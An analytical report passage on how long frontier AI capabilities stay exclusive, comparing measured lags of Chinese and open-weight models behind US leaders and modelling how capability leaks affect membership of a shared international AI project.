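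Discoveries also stay exclusive longer when outsiders don't know there is anything to find. Clancy thinks ideas that look important only in retrospect are the least likely to be discovered independently, because few people are searching for them. The division between Soviet and American mathematics during the Cold War is an example. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. After the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

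An AI project can hide a technique that contributes to a general improvement, though it can't easily hide a new ability that it sells to customers. If a model gets better for ten reasons, outsiders see the total improvement but don't know that a tenth of it came from an unusual way of ordering the training data. Many such techniques together could be worth as much as a single breakthrough like reasoning, and they would probably stay secret longer.

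The project can also delay the news that its method works. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper about four months earlier. DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for about nine months. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed imitators significantly. If outsiders need six months to reproduce a result once they know it is possible, keeping quiet for four months extends the project's lead to ten months, unless someone finds the method in the meantime. Each additional month of silence adds less to the expected lead, because the chance that someone has already found the method keeps growing.

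### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research make it cheaper to search for ideas, including ones others have already found. At $100 per million tokens, the 14 million tokens behind Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm would cost $1,400. This probably understates the cost of such a discovery for the reason Merton gave: it leaves out attempts on problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI's models solved fewer than 10 percent of the open problems it gave them before the October release. Still, an outsider that knew which problem had a solution could avoid most of the failures.

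The leader can run more of this research than anyone else, and with a better model. OpenAI spent millions of dollars running roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, for a total of about 880,000 agent-hours. The table shows how long an outsider with the same model and fewer agents would need, on the simplifying assumption that the work divides evenly among the agents.

| Agents | Time to solve the problem | Delay behind the leader |
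|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.7 days | None |
| 1,000 | 37 days | 33 days |
| 100 | 1 year | 1 year |

If a new model made every agent ten times as productive, the outsider with 1,000 agents would be about three days behind on this problem instead of 33, but it would fall further behind overall. At the original speed, the leader could solve about 100 problems of this difficulty in a year and the outsider 10, a lead of 90. At ten times the speed, the lead would be 900. Faster research shortens how long each secret lasts but increases the number of secrets the leader has at any moment.

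Outsiders can make up for some of this by sharing their results. Twenty developers with 500 agents each together have as many agents as OpenAI used, and if they publish what they find, as many Chinese developers do, each can build on the others' work. They would still duplicate some work, and the leader can read their publications while keeping its own results secret.

Results in mathematics probably make rediscovery by AI look easier than it would be in AI development. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, but testing a new training method requires training models, which takes chips. If agents gave every developer more ideas than it could test, the number of chips would matter even more than now. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that AI's help with AI research was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It expected this to change within a few years, possibly widening the gap in capability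 even if the gap in compute stayed the same. The mathematical results of the following autumn make that more likely, at least for research that needs few experiments.

On balance, AI-run research should favour the leader as long as it has many more chips and keeps its best model for itself. OpenAI kept its best model for itself in its work on Navier–Stokes, using one significantly more capable than the model it was selling. A project that sold its best research model would give up part of this advantage, because outsiders could use the model to look for the project's methods, even if they never trained on its answers.

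## How far behind outsiders are

An outsider's lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and the outsider matching it. Most recent measurements put the best Chinese and open-weight models three to eight months behind the leading American ones. The measurements differ partly because they test different skills, and partly because there are several ways to convert a gap in scores into months.

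### From scores to months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average would be unfair to a model that had taken only the hard tests. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the ECI instead estimates two numbers for each benchmark: its difficulty d, which is the ability needed to score 50 percent, and its slope a, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model of ability θ should then score

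1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

and its ECI is the θ that best fits all its results. The table gives some of Epoch AI's scores from May 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

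When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader at the time. The frontier had passed K2.6's score five months earlier, with Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 6.1 points takes 5.2 months.

Epoch AI's own rule makes it easier for a follower to count as caught up. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts a model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. Suppose K2.6 passed that test against GPT-5.2 Pro but not against GPT-5.3 Codex. Its lag would then be only 2.4 months, counted from 5 February. The choice of rule can therefore halve the lag with the same scores.

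The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes every other score in the table. Scores also change as new results come in. The score for OpenAI's o3 rose from 144 in October 2025 to 147 in May 2026, a difference equal to more than two months of progress.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 15 percent early in 2026 to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. K2.6 scored 4 percent below GPT-5.4 Pro but was five months behind. Percentages mean little on a scale like the ECI, because adding 100 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap without changing any model's ability.

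### Measurements of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with a range of 0 to 14. The gap closed for a time in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored about as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

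Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (7 to 11). If an open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with, the lag would be six months. That is closer to the gap in points, since 8 points of progress takes about seven months at 14 points a year. The increase since October is weak evidence that the lag has grown, because the earlier estimate's range includes four months and Epoch AI calculated the two averages differently.

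The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found a longer lag. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI's method resembles the ECI but uses individual tasks and gives them all the same slope. On its scale, every 400 points a model gains multiply its odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time.

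CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and weighted the fields equally. The last column shows each benchmark's implied weight, assuming only these nine count.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 32% | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | No score | 46% | 20% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 41% | 44% | 10% |
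| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 73% | 74% | 10% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 74% | 10% |
| GPQA (science) | 96% | 87% | 90% | 10% |
| Three maths competitions | 96–100% | 90–93% | 96–97% | 20% |

The weighting is the easiest part of this method to criticise, because almost the whole gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks, which carry half the weight. On the other six, V4 Pro was within 7 points of GPT-5.5. The abstract puzzles alone count as much as all three maths competitions. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. It ran agents with its own software and spending limits, and its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

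In CAISI's favour, it chose the benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that it was running the model correctly. Weighting hard tests heavily is also reasonable, because two models that both score nearly 100 percent in maths may still differ greatly in ability.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which put it six months behind. Some of the apparent improvement from eight months to six probably comes from a change of tests. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on every software, science and maths test, but the GLM-5.2 assessment lists no abstract puzzles and added a second hacking test.

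Estimates of a single model's lag can vary widely, as they do for Kimi K3, from July 2026. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 put K3 about 1.5 months behind. On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The ECI is the better guide to general ability because it covers more subjects and Moonshot did not choose the tests.

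### Measurements of hacking skill

Governments have studied hacking skill especially closely because the lag is also the time defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

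The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models released four months before it. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag.

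*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of K3 that included ExploitBench, which is based on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. K3 scored 32 percent and the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved a full exploit, which would let an attacker run any code on the target, while the American models averaged 20 out of 41. In the 32-step network attack, the American models reached step 28.5 on average and K3 reached step 17, though K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts.

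K3 was probably three to five months behind, despite the gap between 32 and 76 percent. It did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated equal to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. Opus 4.6 was released in February. K3 did worse than GPT-5.5, which was released in April and had scored 41 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's slightly earlier tests. The gap in scores was so large because the frontier had advanced very quickly that spring.

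In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, based on Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI used its own tests, so the figure doesn't show that the lag had grown since AISI's report. A model that far behind can still do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

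### Why the figures disagree

The table lists the main estimates by date.

| Source and date | Follower | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models since 2023 | General ability | 3.5 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models in 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 by the strict rule) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
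| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General ability | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

Public tests tend to make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. A developer can train its model on problems like those in a public benchmark, and Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones, plausibly for this reason. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on the private PortBench. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored nearly the same as V4 Pro on both. PortBench may just be harder, in which case any weaker model would fall further behind on it.

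The lag also seems to be longer on long tasks than on short ones. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

The measured lag also depends on which followers are counted. Just Security gives an average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023, twice Epoch AI's average for open-weight models over much the same period. One reason is that the best open-weight model was sometimes American, as in 2024. The choice of follower made less difference by April 2026, because the best open-weight models were Chinese and K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's best closed model.

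Most countries have no frontier developer but can download what others publish, so the open-weight lag is the relevant one for them. In May 2025 France's Mistral released Mistral Medium 3, which was almost eight months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's scores. Anyone could already download a DeepSeek model that scored two points higher. An outsider with the chips to run the best open-weight model is therefore never much further behind than that model is.

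### Models that leaders have not released

All of these measurements start from the date a model came out, but a developer's own staff can use it earlier. If the leader and the follower both hold their models back,

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

For example, suppose members of a shared project used a model for four months before its release, and outsiders released a matching model five months after that release, having finished it a month earlier. Members would have had the capability to themselves for eight months.

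scaling01 notes that Anthropic staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and offered it to selected customers, which gives some idea of the leader's delay. The follower's delay may be shorter because American developers do more safety testing, and scaling01 guesses that this could add a month to the true lag. OpenAI's use of an unreleased model on the Navier–Stokes problem also suggests that public comparisons miss part of the lead.

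Mythos Preview also illustrates a second problem with the usual lag, which measures how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. This backward-looking measure doesn't reflect a sudden advance until the follower reaches it. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 and projects that Chinese models will reach that score in March 2027, with a range from December 2026 to June 2027. That would be 11 months after the model's announcement, roughly twice K3's backward-looking lag. The projection assumes that Chinese models keep improving at the same rate.

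A coalition deciding what to offer new members needs to know how long a capability will stay exclusive, so it needs the forward-looking figure. The backward-looking figure is more reliable because it uses only existing models.

### Whether ten times the compute buys a longer lead

The lag is short considering how much less compute the followers have. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it.

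If better methods available to everyone explained all of this, the compute needed to reach a given score would have to fall about 170-fold a year, which is implausible. Followers probably also need less compute because they know which approaches work and can train on the leaders' outputs. The compute figures are also rough, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Compute doesn't predict scores well among American models either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, yet it scored lower.

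National totals show a smaller but still large difference. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent. The imbalance may be growing. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute think tank, David Feith writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also describes China's deficit as large and growing.

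Benchmarks miss some of the benefits of more compute. They don't measure how many users a developer can serve or, as scaling01 points out, how large a model is and how much reasoning it needs to reach an answer.

The measurements so far don't show a clear trend in the lag. Epoch AI's estimate rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell, but changes in method could explain much of either shift. SCSP's figures showed the gap in points widening during 2025, while Bloomberg Intelligence's showed it shrinking in 2026. scaling01's July slopes suggest a fairly steady gap between OpenAI, which was gaining 14.3 ECI points a year, and Moonshot and Z.AI, which were gaining 13.8 and 16.2, though Anthropic was gaining 25.

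The difference in ability can grow even when the lag stays constant. A six-month lag equals 7 points when the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and 12.5 points when it rises by 25.

The lag seems more likely to grow than to shrink in 2027, because Chinese developers now face tighter limits on overseas chips and distillation. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. This is a forecast, and developers have found ways around earlier restrictions.

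### What a lag does not reveal about leaks

The lag reflects everything outsiders have copied, stolen, learned from recruits and worked out for themselves. Without distillation, a five-month lag might have been six months or twelve. Nobody has measured what the lag would be without leaks, so the figures can't settle the dispute over how much of outsiders' progress comes from it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation.

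Comparing the lag across skills might give a clue to how capability leaks. The Decoder suggests that K3 did poorly at hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that distilled Claude would collect many general coding answers but few attacks. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with such filters off, so those models showed abilities that ordinary customers could hardly reach.

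GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well. The American agencies also accuse Z.AI of distillation, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six months overall. Z.AI may have trained the hacking skill on its own, or collected answers that got past the filters, and GLM-5.2's scores would look the same either way.

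## What membership is worth when capability leaks

A four-month lag can make membership of a shared project very valuable or nearly worthless, depending on what members use those months for. An outsider that gets a better medical model four months late misses little if doctors will use it for ten years, but an outsider that waits four months for a model that finds software flaws misses much more if everyone has fixed those flaws by then. Adding leaks to the simple coalition game, in which no more than three identical countries cooperate, can show how they affect the number of countries that join.

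### The coalition game with leaks

Suppose each member gets an exclusive benefit worth v from using the project's model, in addition to what it gets from the public good. If an outsider gets a share s of the same benefit through distillation, theft, recruits or its own research, the membership premium is (1 − s)v.

A member that leaves a coalition of k countries gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 on the public good. As before, the unit is b²/c. The member stays if the premium is at least as large as that gain:

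(1 − s)v ≥ (k − 1)(k − 3)/2

Solving for k, the largest stable coalition is the whole-number part of

2 + √(1 + 2(1 − s)v)

The table applies this to ten countries with v = 24 and b = c = 1. The fourth column gives the gain the coalition achieves on the public good, as a share of the gain from full cooperation.

| Share outsiders obtain (s) | Premium | Members | Share of public-good gain | Total payoff of an outsider |
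|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 9 | 89% | 81.5 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 7 | 62% | 63.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 4 | 22% | 43.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 12% | 39.5 |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured v for an AI project. A value of 24 is generous, since a member of a three-country coalition gets only 11.5 from the public good in this example. In the first two rows, the last member is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, so a slightly larger leak would make it leave.

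The last column shows that outsiders are worse off when they can copy more. At s = 0.9 an outsider gets 21.6 from the copied model, but the coalition has shrunk from nine members to four and produces far less of the public good. No single outsider can prevent this by declining to copy, since the others would keep copying.

A more valuable model can make up for leaks, but only if it is much more valuable. At s = 0.9, v would have to be 120, five times as much, to keep seven members in the coalition.

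### From a lag to a share

The share s depends on how quickly an advance loses its value. Suppose the benefit from an advance shrinks at a rate of d a year. Members collect it from the first day, while outsiders start L years later. The part that is left by then is e^(−dL) of the total. If outsiders only ever manage to copy a fraction φ of the benefit, they obtain

s = φ·e^(−dL)

In the next table, φ is 1, so outsiders eventually copy everything, and v is still 24. The table shows s and the number of members for three lags.

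| Lag | Value halves every 7 years (d = 0.1) | Value halves every year | Value halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.97, 3 members | 0.79, 5 members | 0.63, 6 members |
| 8 months | 0.94, 4 members | 0.63, 6 members | 0.40, 7 members |
| 12 months | 0.90, 4 members | 0.50, 7 members | 0.25, 8 members |

Most measured lags fall between the top row and the middle one. If the value lasts, tripling the lag from four months to twelve adds only one member. Permanently denying outsiders half of the benefit (φ = 0.5) would raise membership from three to seven, even with a four-month lag.

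The right value of d probably differs from state to state. A model loses its rank within months, but it doesn't become less useful to a hospital when a better one appears. A state that wants AI for public services therefore has a low d and can wait for a copy, while one that wants an advantage over rivals has a high d and would value membership more.

Lags of less than a year also occur outside AI. *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) cites Edwin Mansfield's 1985 finding that information about a new product or process gets out, on average, about a year after its discovery. Companies have still kept forming joint research ventures, which suggests that a temporary advantage can be enough to justify joining when its value is short-lived or when members save money by sharing the work.

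### What the theory of research cooperation adds

The game so far gives members the exclusive benefit at no cost. In practice they have to pay for the research, and leaks affect how much they are willing to spend.

Much of the theory builds on a 1988 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin about two firms whose research lowers their production costs. The standard result in this literature, as Atallah describes it, is that coordination reduces research when little leaks between firms and increases it when a lot does. When little leaks, each firm's progress mainly hurts the other, so partners hold back. Partners do more research when a lot leaks because each firm's progress then mainly helps the other, and they take that benefit into account. Leaks are therefore one reason to cooperate. But the model has only two firms, which leaves no outsiders, so it can't show who would leave.

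The closest published match to the AI problem is a climate model. El-Sayed and Rubio (2013), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change*, let countries decide first whether to join, then how much to invest in clean technology, and finally how much to emit. Members share all their findings and choose their investment together. Outsiders get only a fraction of what others discover. The stable agreement has at most six members, and the number falls to three as the leak grows. For ten countries, their cost formulas imply these limits:

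| Share of findings that leaks to outsiders | Members |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 6 |
| 5–25% | 5 |
| 25–48% | 4 |
| More than 48% | 3 |

The limit of six holds even if nothing leaks. The formulas then require n⁴ to be at least 2(n − 1)⁴ + 1, which six countries just meet (1,296 against 1,251) and seven do not (2,401 against 2,593). The technology is exclusive, but its purpose is to limit climate change, which benefits outsiders too. An AI project would face the same limit if its model were used mostly for work that helps everyone, such as preventing pandemics, and perfect security would not help it add many members.

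El-Sayed and Rubio also considered a looser agreement, in which members share findings but each decides alone how much to invest. Every country joins this agreement no matter how much leaks to outsiders, but it achieves only a small part of the possible gain.

Carraro and Siniscalco gave an earlier example in which all countries join a climate agreement that includes shared research. They assumed that outsiders get none of the research, and Rubio points out that they did not calculate how much the countries gain.

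Rubio's model contains an exception that depends on whether a partial technology is useful. With ten members and a 5 percent leak, each member does a tenth of the research needed for completely clean energy. If climate damage is severe enough, a country that leaves will still want the complete technology and will have to do 95 percent of the research itself. Since costs rise with the square of the effort, that research costs about 91 times what the country would spend as a member. Even with a 50 percent leak, it would cost 44 times as much.

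For most uses of AI, a slightly worse model is only slightly less useful. But some tasks require a minimum level of capability. Kimi K3 never achieved a full exploit in testing, so a state that wanted full exploits would have gained very little from a copy only as capable as K3.

Other models allow several rival groups to form. Heumesser (2008), in *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS*, reviews work by Yi and Shin in which findings leak to outsiders as freely as they pass between members. Under this assumption, small groups and lone countries always earn more than members of large groups, because they benefit from the large groups' research without paying for it. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, concludes that a single group of everyone is rarely stable when a lot leaks. Groups that can reject applicants become more concentrated and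 do more research than groups that must accept anyone. Presumably a member is less inclined to leave if no other group has to accept it.

### When leaks make a coalition larger

Atallah's model gives the opposite result over most of its range. In the model, ten firms compete in one market, and some form a research venture whose members can refuse to admit others. Sharing findings inside the venture also increases leaks to firms outside it.

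| Share of members' findings that leaks out | Firms in the venture |
|---|---|
| 0–40% | 6 |
| 50–60% | 7 |
| 70% | 8 |
| 80–90% | 10 |
| 100% | 2 |

When little capability leaks to outsiders, other firms want to join the coalition, but members keep them out because each newcomer would become a stronger competitor. As more leaks, outsiders become strong competitors anyway, so members lose less by admitting them. When all of it leaks, the coalition collapses. Its members stop sharing with one another, and most firms prefer to stay out.

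The larger ventures are not more productive. As leaks increase, each member spends less on research, while each outsider spends more. At 80 or 90 percent leakage, all ten firms belong to the venture, but each does less research than a member of the six-firm venture did.

Members also keep sharing with one another despite substantial leaks. A venture of three firms facing seven outsiders shares everything as long as less than 76 percent of it leaks. For two firms facing eight outsiders, the threshold is still 56 percent.

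Whether leaks shrink or enlarge an AI project depends on what limits its size. If states stay out because they would rather enjoy the public good without contributing, leaks remove a reason to join. If members are keeping rivals out, leaks weaken their reason for doing so. *Endogenous Formation of Joint Ventures with Efficiency Gains* (Yi, 1998) describes the second motive, with members of a large venture excluding rivals partly to keep those rivals' costs high. A project among allies would probably contain both kinds of state. Its smaller members would be tempted to leave, and its leading member would be reluctant to admit potential competitors.

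### The share a departing member would obtain

The formula uses the same s for every outsider, but a member deciding whether to stay cares about the share of the benefit it would itself obtain after leaving. That share might be 80 percent for a state with its own AI developers, large data centres and staff who had worked on the project, and 20 percent for a state with none of these. In a coalition of seven with v = 24, the premium has to be at least 12 for a member to stay. The less capable state's premium is 19.2, so it stays. The more capable state's is 4.8, so it leaves, even though the project probably needs its chips and money most.

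The other six members could pay the first state to stay. Covering its shortfall of 7.2 would take 1.2 from each. Each gains 5.5 on the public good from having a seventh member, so the payment is worthwhile. But it rewards a member for being able to copy the project, and others might then develop the same ability so they can demand a payment too.

Leaving is also less attractive if the project can't continue without the leaver. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, prove that the limit of three members depends on how the cost of each further unit of contribution rises, and that other plausible costs allow coalitions of any size. In one of their examples, each country contributes either one unit or nothing, and each unit costs its contributor 6.5 and is worth 1 to every country. Seven members would each gain 0.5. Six members would each lose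 0.5, so if one of the seven leaves, the rest stop contributing.

If a frontier model cost so much that only seven states together could afford it, a state that left would have no model to copy. Today, single companies can pay for frontier models, but that could change if costs rise much faster than companies' revenues.

The exclusive benefit may also grow as members bring in more money, chips and data. If v is 3(k − 1), which is again 24 for nine members, the game gives coalitions of nine, six, four and four members for leaks of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, almost the same as before. The coalition keeps a fourth member even when everything leaks, because a country that leaves makes the project smaller and so has less to copy. Sacco and Zaccour get a more optimistic result from their model of members-only benefits, in which any coalition that holds together at all grows to include every country.

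### What a copy costs and what it lacks

Copying also costs money, which adds to the premium. At s = 0.9 and v = 24, an outsider that pays 2.4 for its copy is 4.8 worse off than a member, and the coalition has five members instead of four. If copying costs 6, the coalition has six members. Membership dues reduce the premium, so dues equal to the cost of copying cancel this effect. Once one outsider publishes an open-weight copy, the others can use it for little more than the cost of running it.

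A copied model also lacks much of what makes the original useful. Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and that the weights are only one part of it. Members of a shared project would also be getting a service that includes more than the weights.

| What stays with the project | Why a copy doesn't include it | How outsiders could still catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to serve many users quickly | It depends on chips | Buying, renting or making chips |
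| Coding agents, search and other tools around the model | They are separate software and data | Building similar tools or stealing the software |
| Records of how people use the model and correct it | They come from serving customers | Distillation, or customers of their own |
| Guarantees on security, privacy and reliability | Someone has to be answerable for them | Running the model in their own data centres |

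Moonshot ran into the first of these limits. It paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. K3 was also slow, generating about 33 tokens a second compared with 73 for Claude Fable 5.

Suppose 40 percent of v depends on things a copy lacks, such as chips and tools, so φ is 0.6. If the lag is four months and value halves every seven years, the coalition has six members instead of three. In this example, chips and tools do far more than the lag to hold the coalition together.

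The project's shared chips would mainly encourage states with few chips of their own to stay, because they add to the membership premium only for members that couldn't get enough by themselves. A rich state with its own data centres could leave and run a copy of the model for its whole population.

Studies of ordinary companies also suggest that firms usually capture only part of the value of others' research. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. This is consistent with leaks that are considerable but far from complete, though it doesn't measure s.

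### How investors reacted to two close competitors

Share prices give some idea of what investors think exclusivity is worth. Taboga compares how share prices moved when two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, came close to the frontier. R1 had open weights from the start, and Moonshot had announced that it would release K3's weights later.

| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
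|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |

Nvidia was the main loser in January 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) puts the fall in its value at nearly $600 billion. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. They were reacting mostly to news about costs, so the fall reveals little about the price of exclusivity. Their fear also proved wrong, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

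The K3 episode is more informative because K3 was not especially cheap. A standard set of tests cost only 29 percent less to run on K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The news was that one more company could supply a model of about that quality. Other Chinese developers lost the most, above all Zhipu AI, whose GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model. OpenAI, Anthropic, and companies with large businesses around their models lost much less.

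Taboga attributes this to investors valuing what surrounds a model more than the model itself. On that view, a coalition that offered members only a model would be in Zhipu AI's position, and one that also offered chips, tools and reliable service would be closer to Alphabet's.

The evidence for this is weak. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, which may have few traders. Taboga therefore makes no causal claim. Share prices also respond only to surprises. If investors had long expected a Chinese model to come this close, they would have lowered their valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic before July, so a small fall would not mean exclusivity was worth little.

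The prices customers pay are a more direct measure. Taboga reports figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. Between May and September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23. Open models reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance, yet closed models still handled about 80 percent of the tokens. Customers were paying much more for the last 10 percent of performance, for reliability, or to avoid the trouble of switching.

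That willingness has since weakened. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers had only 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, though their total use was nearly forty times what it had been in January 2025. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that customers pay extra for convenience only until the price gap becomes large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. A state might likewise choose a free copy over coalition membership if the dues are high.

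### Whether a short lead could be decisive

The link between lag and premium holds only if a lead loses its value gradually. Some people argue that a few months with a powerful enough model could bring a permanent advantage. Its owner might use it to break into rivals' military networks and secure its own, or to speed up its AI research so much that nobody could catch up. If so, outsiders that matched the model four months later would still be at a disadvantage.

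We can include this in the game by adding a benefit w that only members can get and a probability p that the lead is long enough to obtain it. The premium becomes (1 − s)v + pw. In the earlier case with a four-month lag and long-lasting value, the coalition had three members. If w is 200, it grows to six when p is 5 percent and to four when p is 1 percent. A small chance of a decisive lead can therefore matter more than the rest of the formula, and nobody knows how large that chance is.

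Faster research alone would not make a lead permanent. Suppose outsiders are four months behind when the leader's new model doubles the speed of its research. Four months later, outsiders have an equally good model, and their research doubles in speed too. The gap in ability has doubled by then, but outsiders now work twice as fast, so they are still four months behind. The lead in time grows only if each advance brings the next one sooner, or if outsiders have too few chips to use the same methods.

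The lead also has to last longer than it takes to exploit. Breaking into a network may take weeks, but turning a better model into new weapons takes years of design, testing and production. A lead of four to eight months makes the argument much stronger for hacking and AI research than for anything that has to be built in factories.

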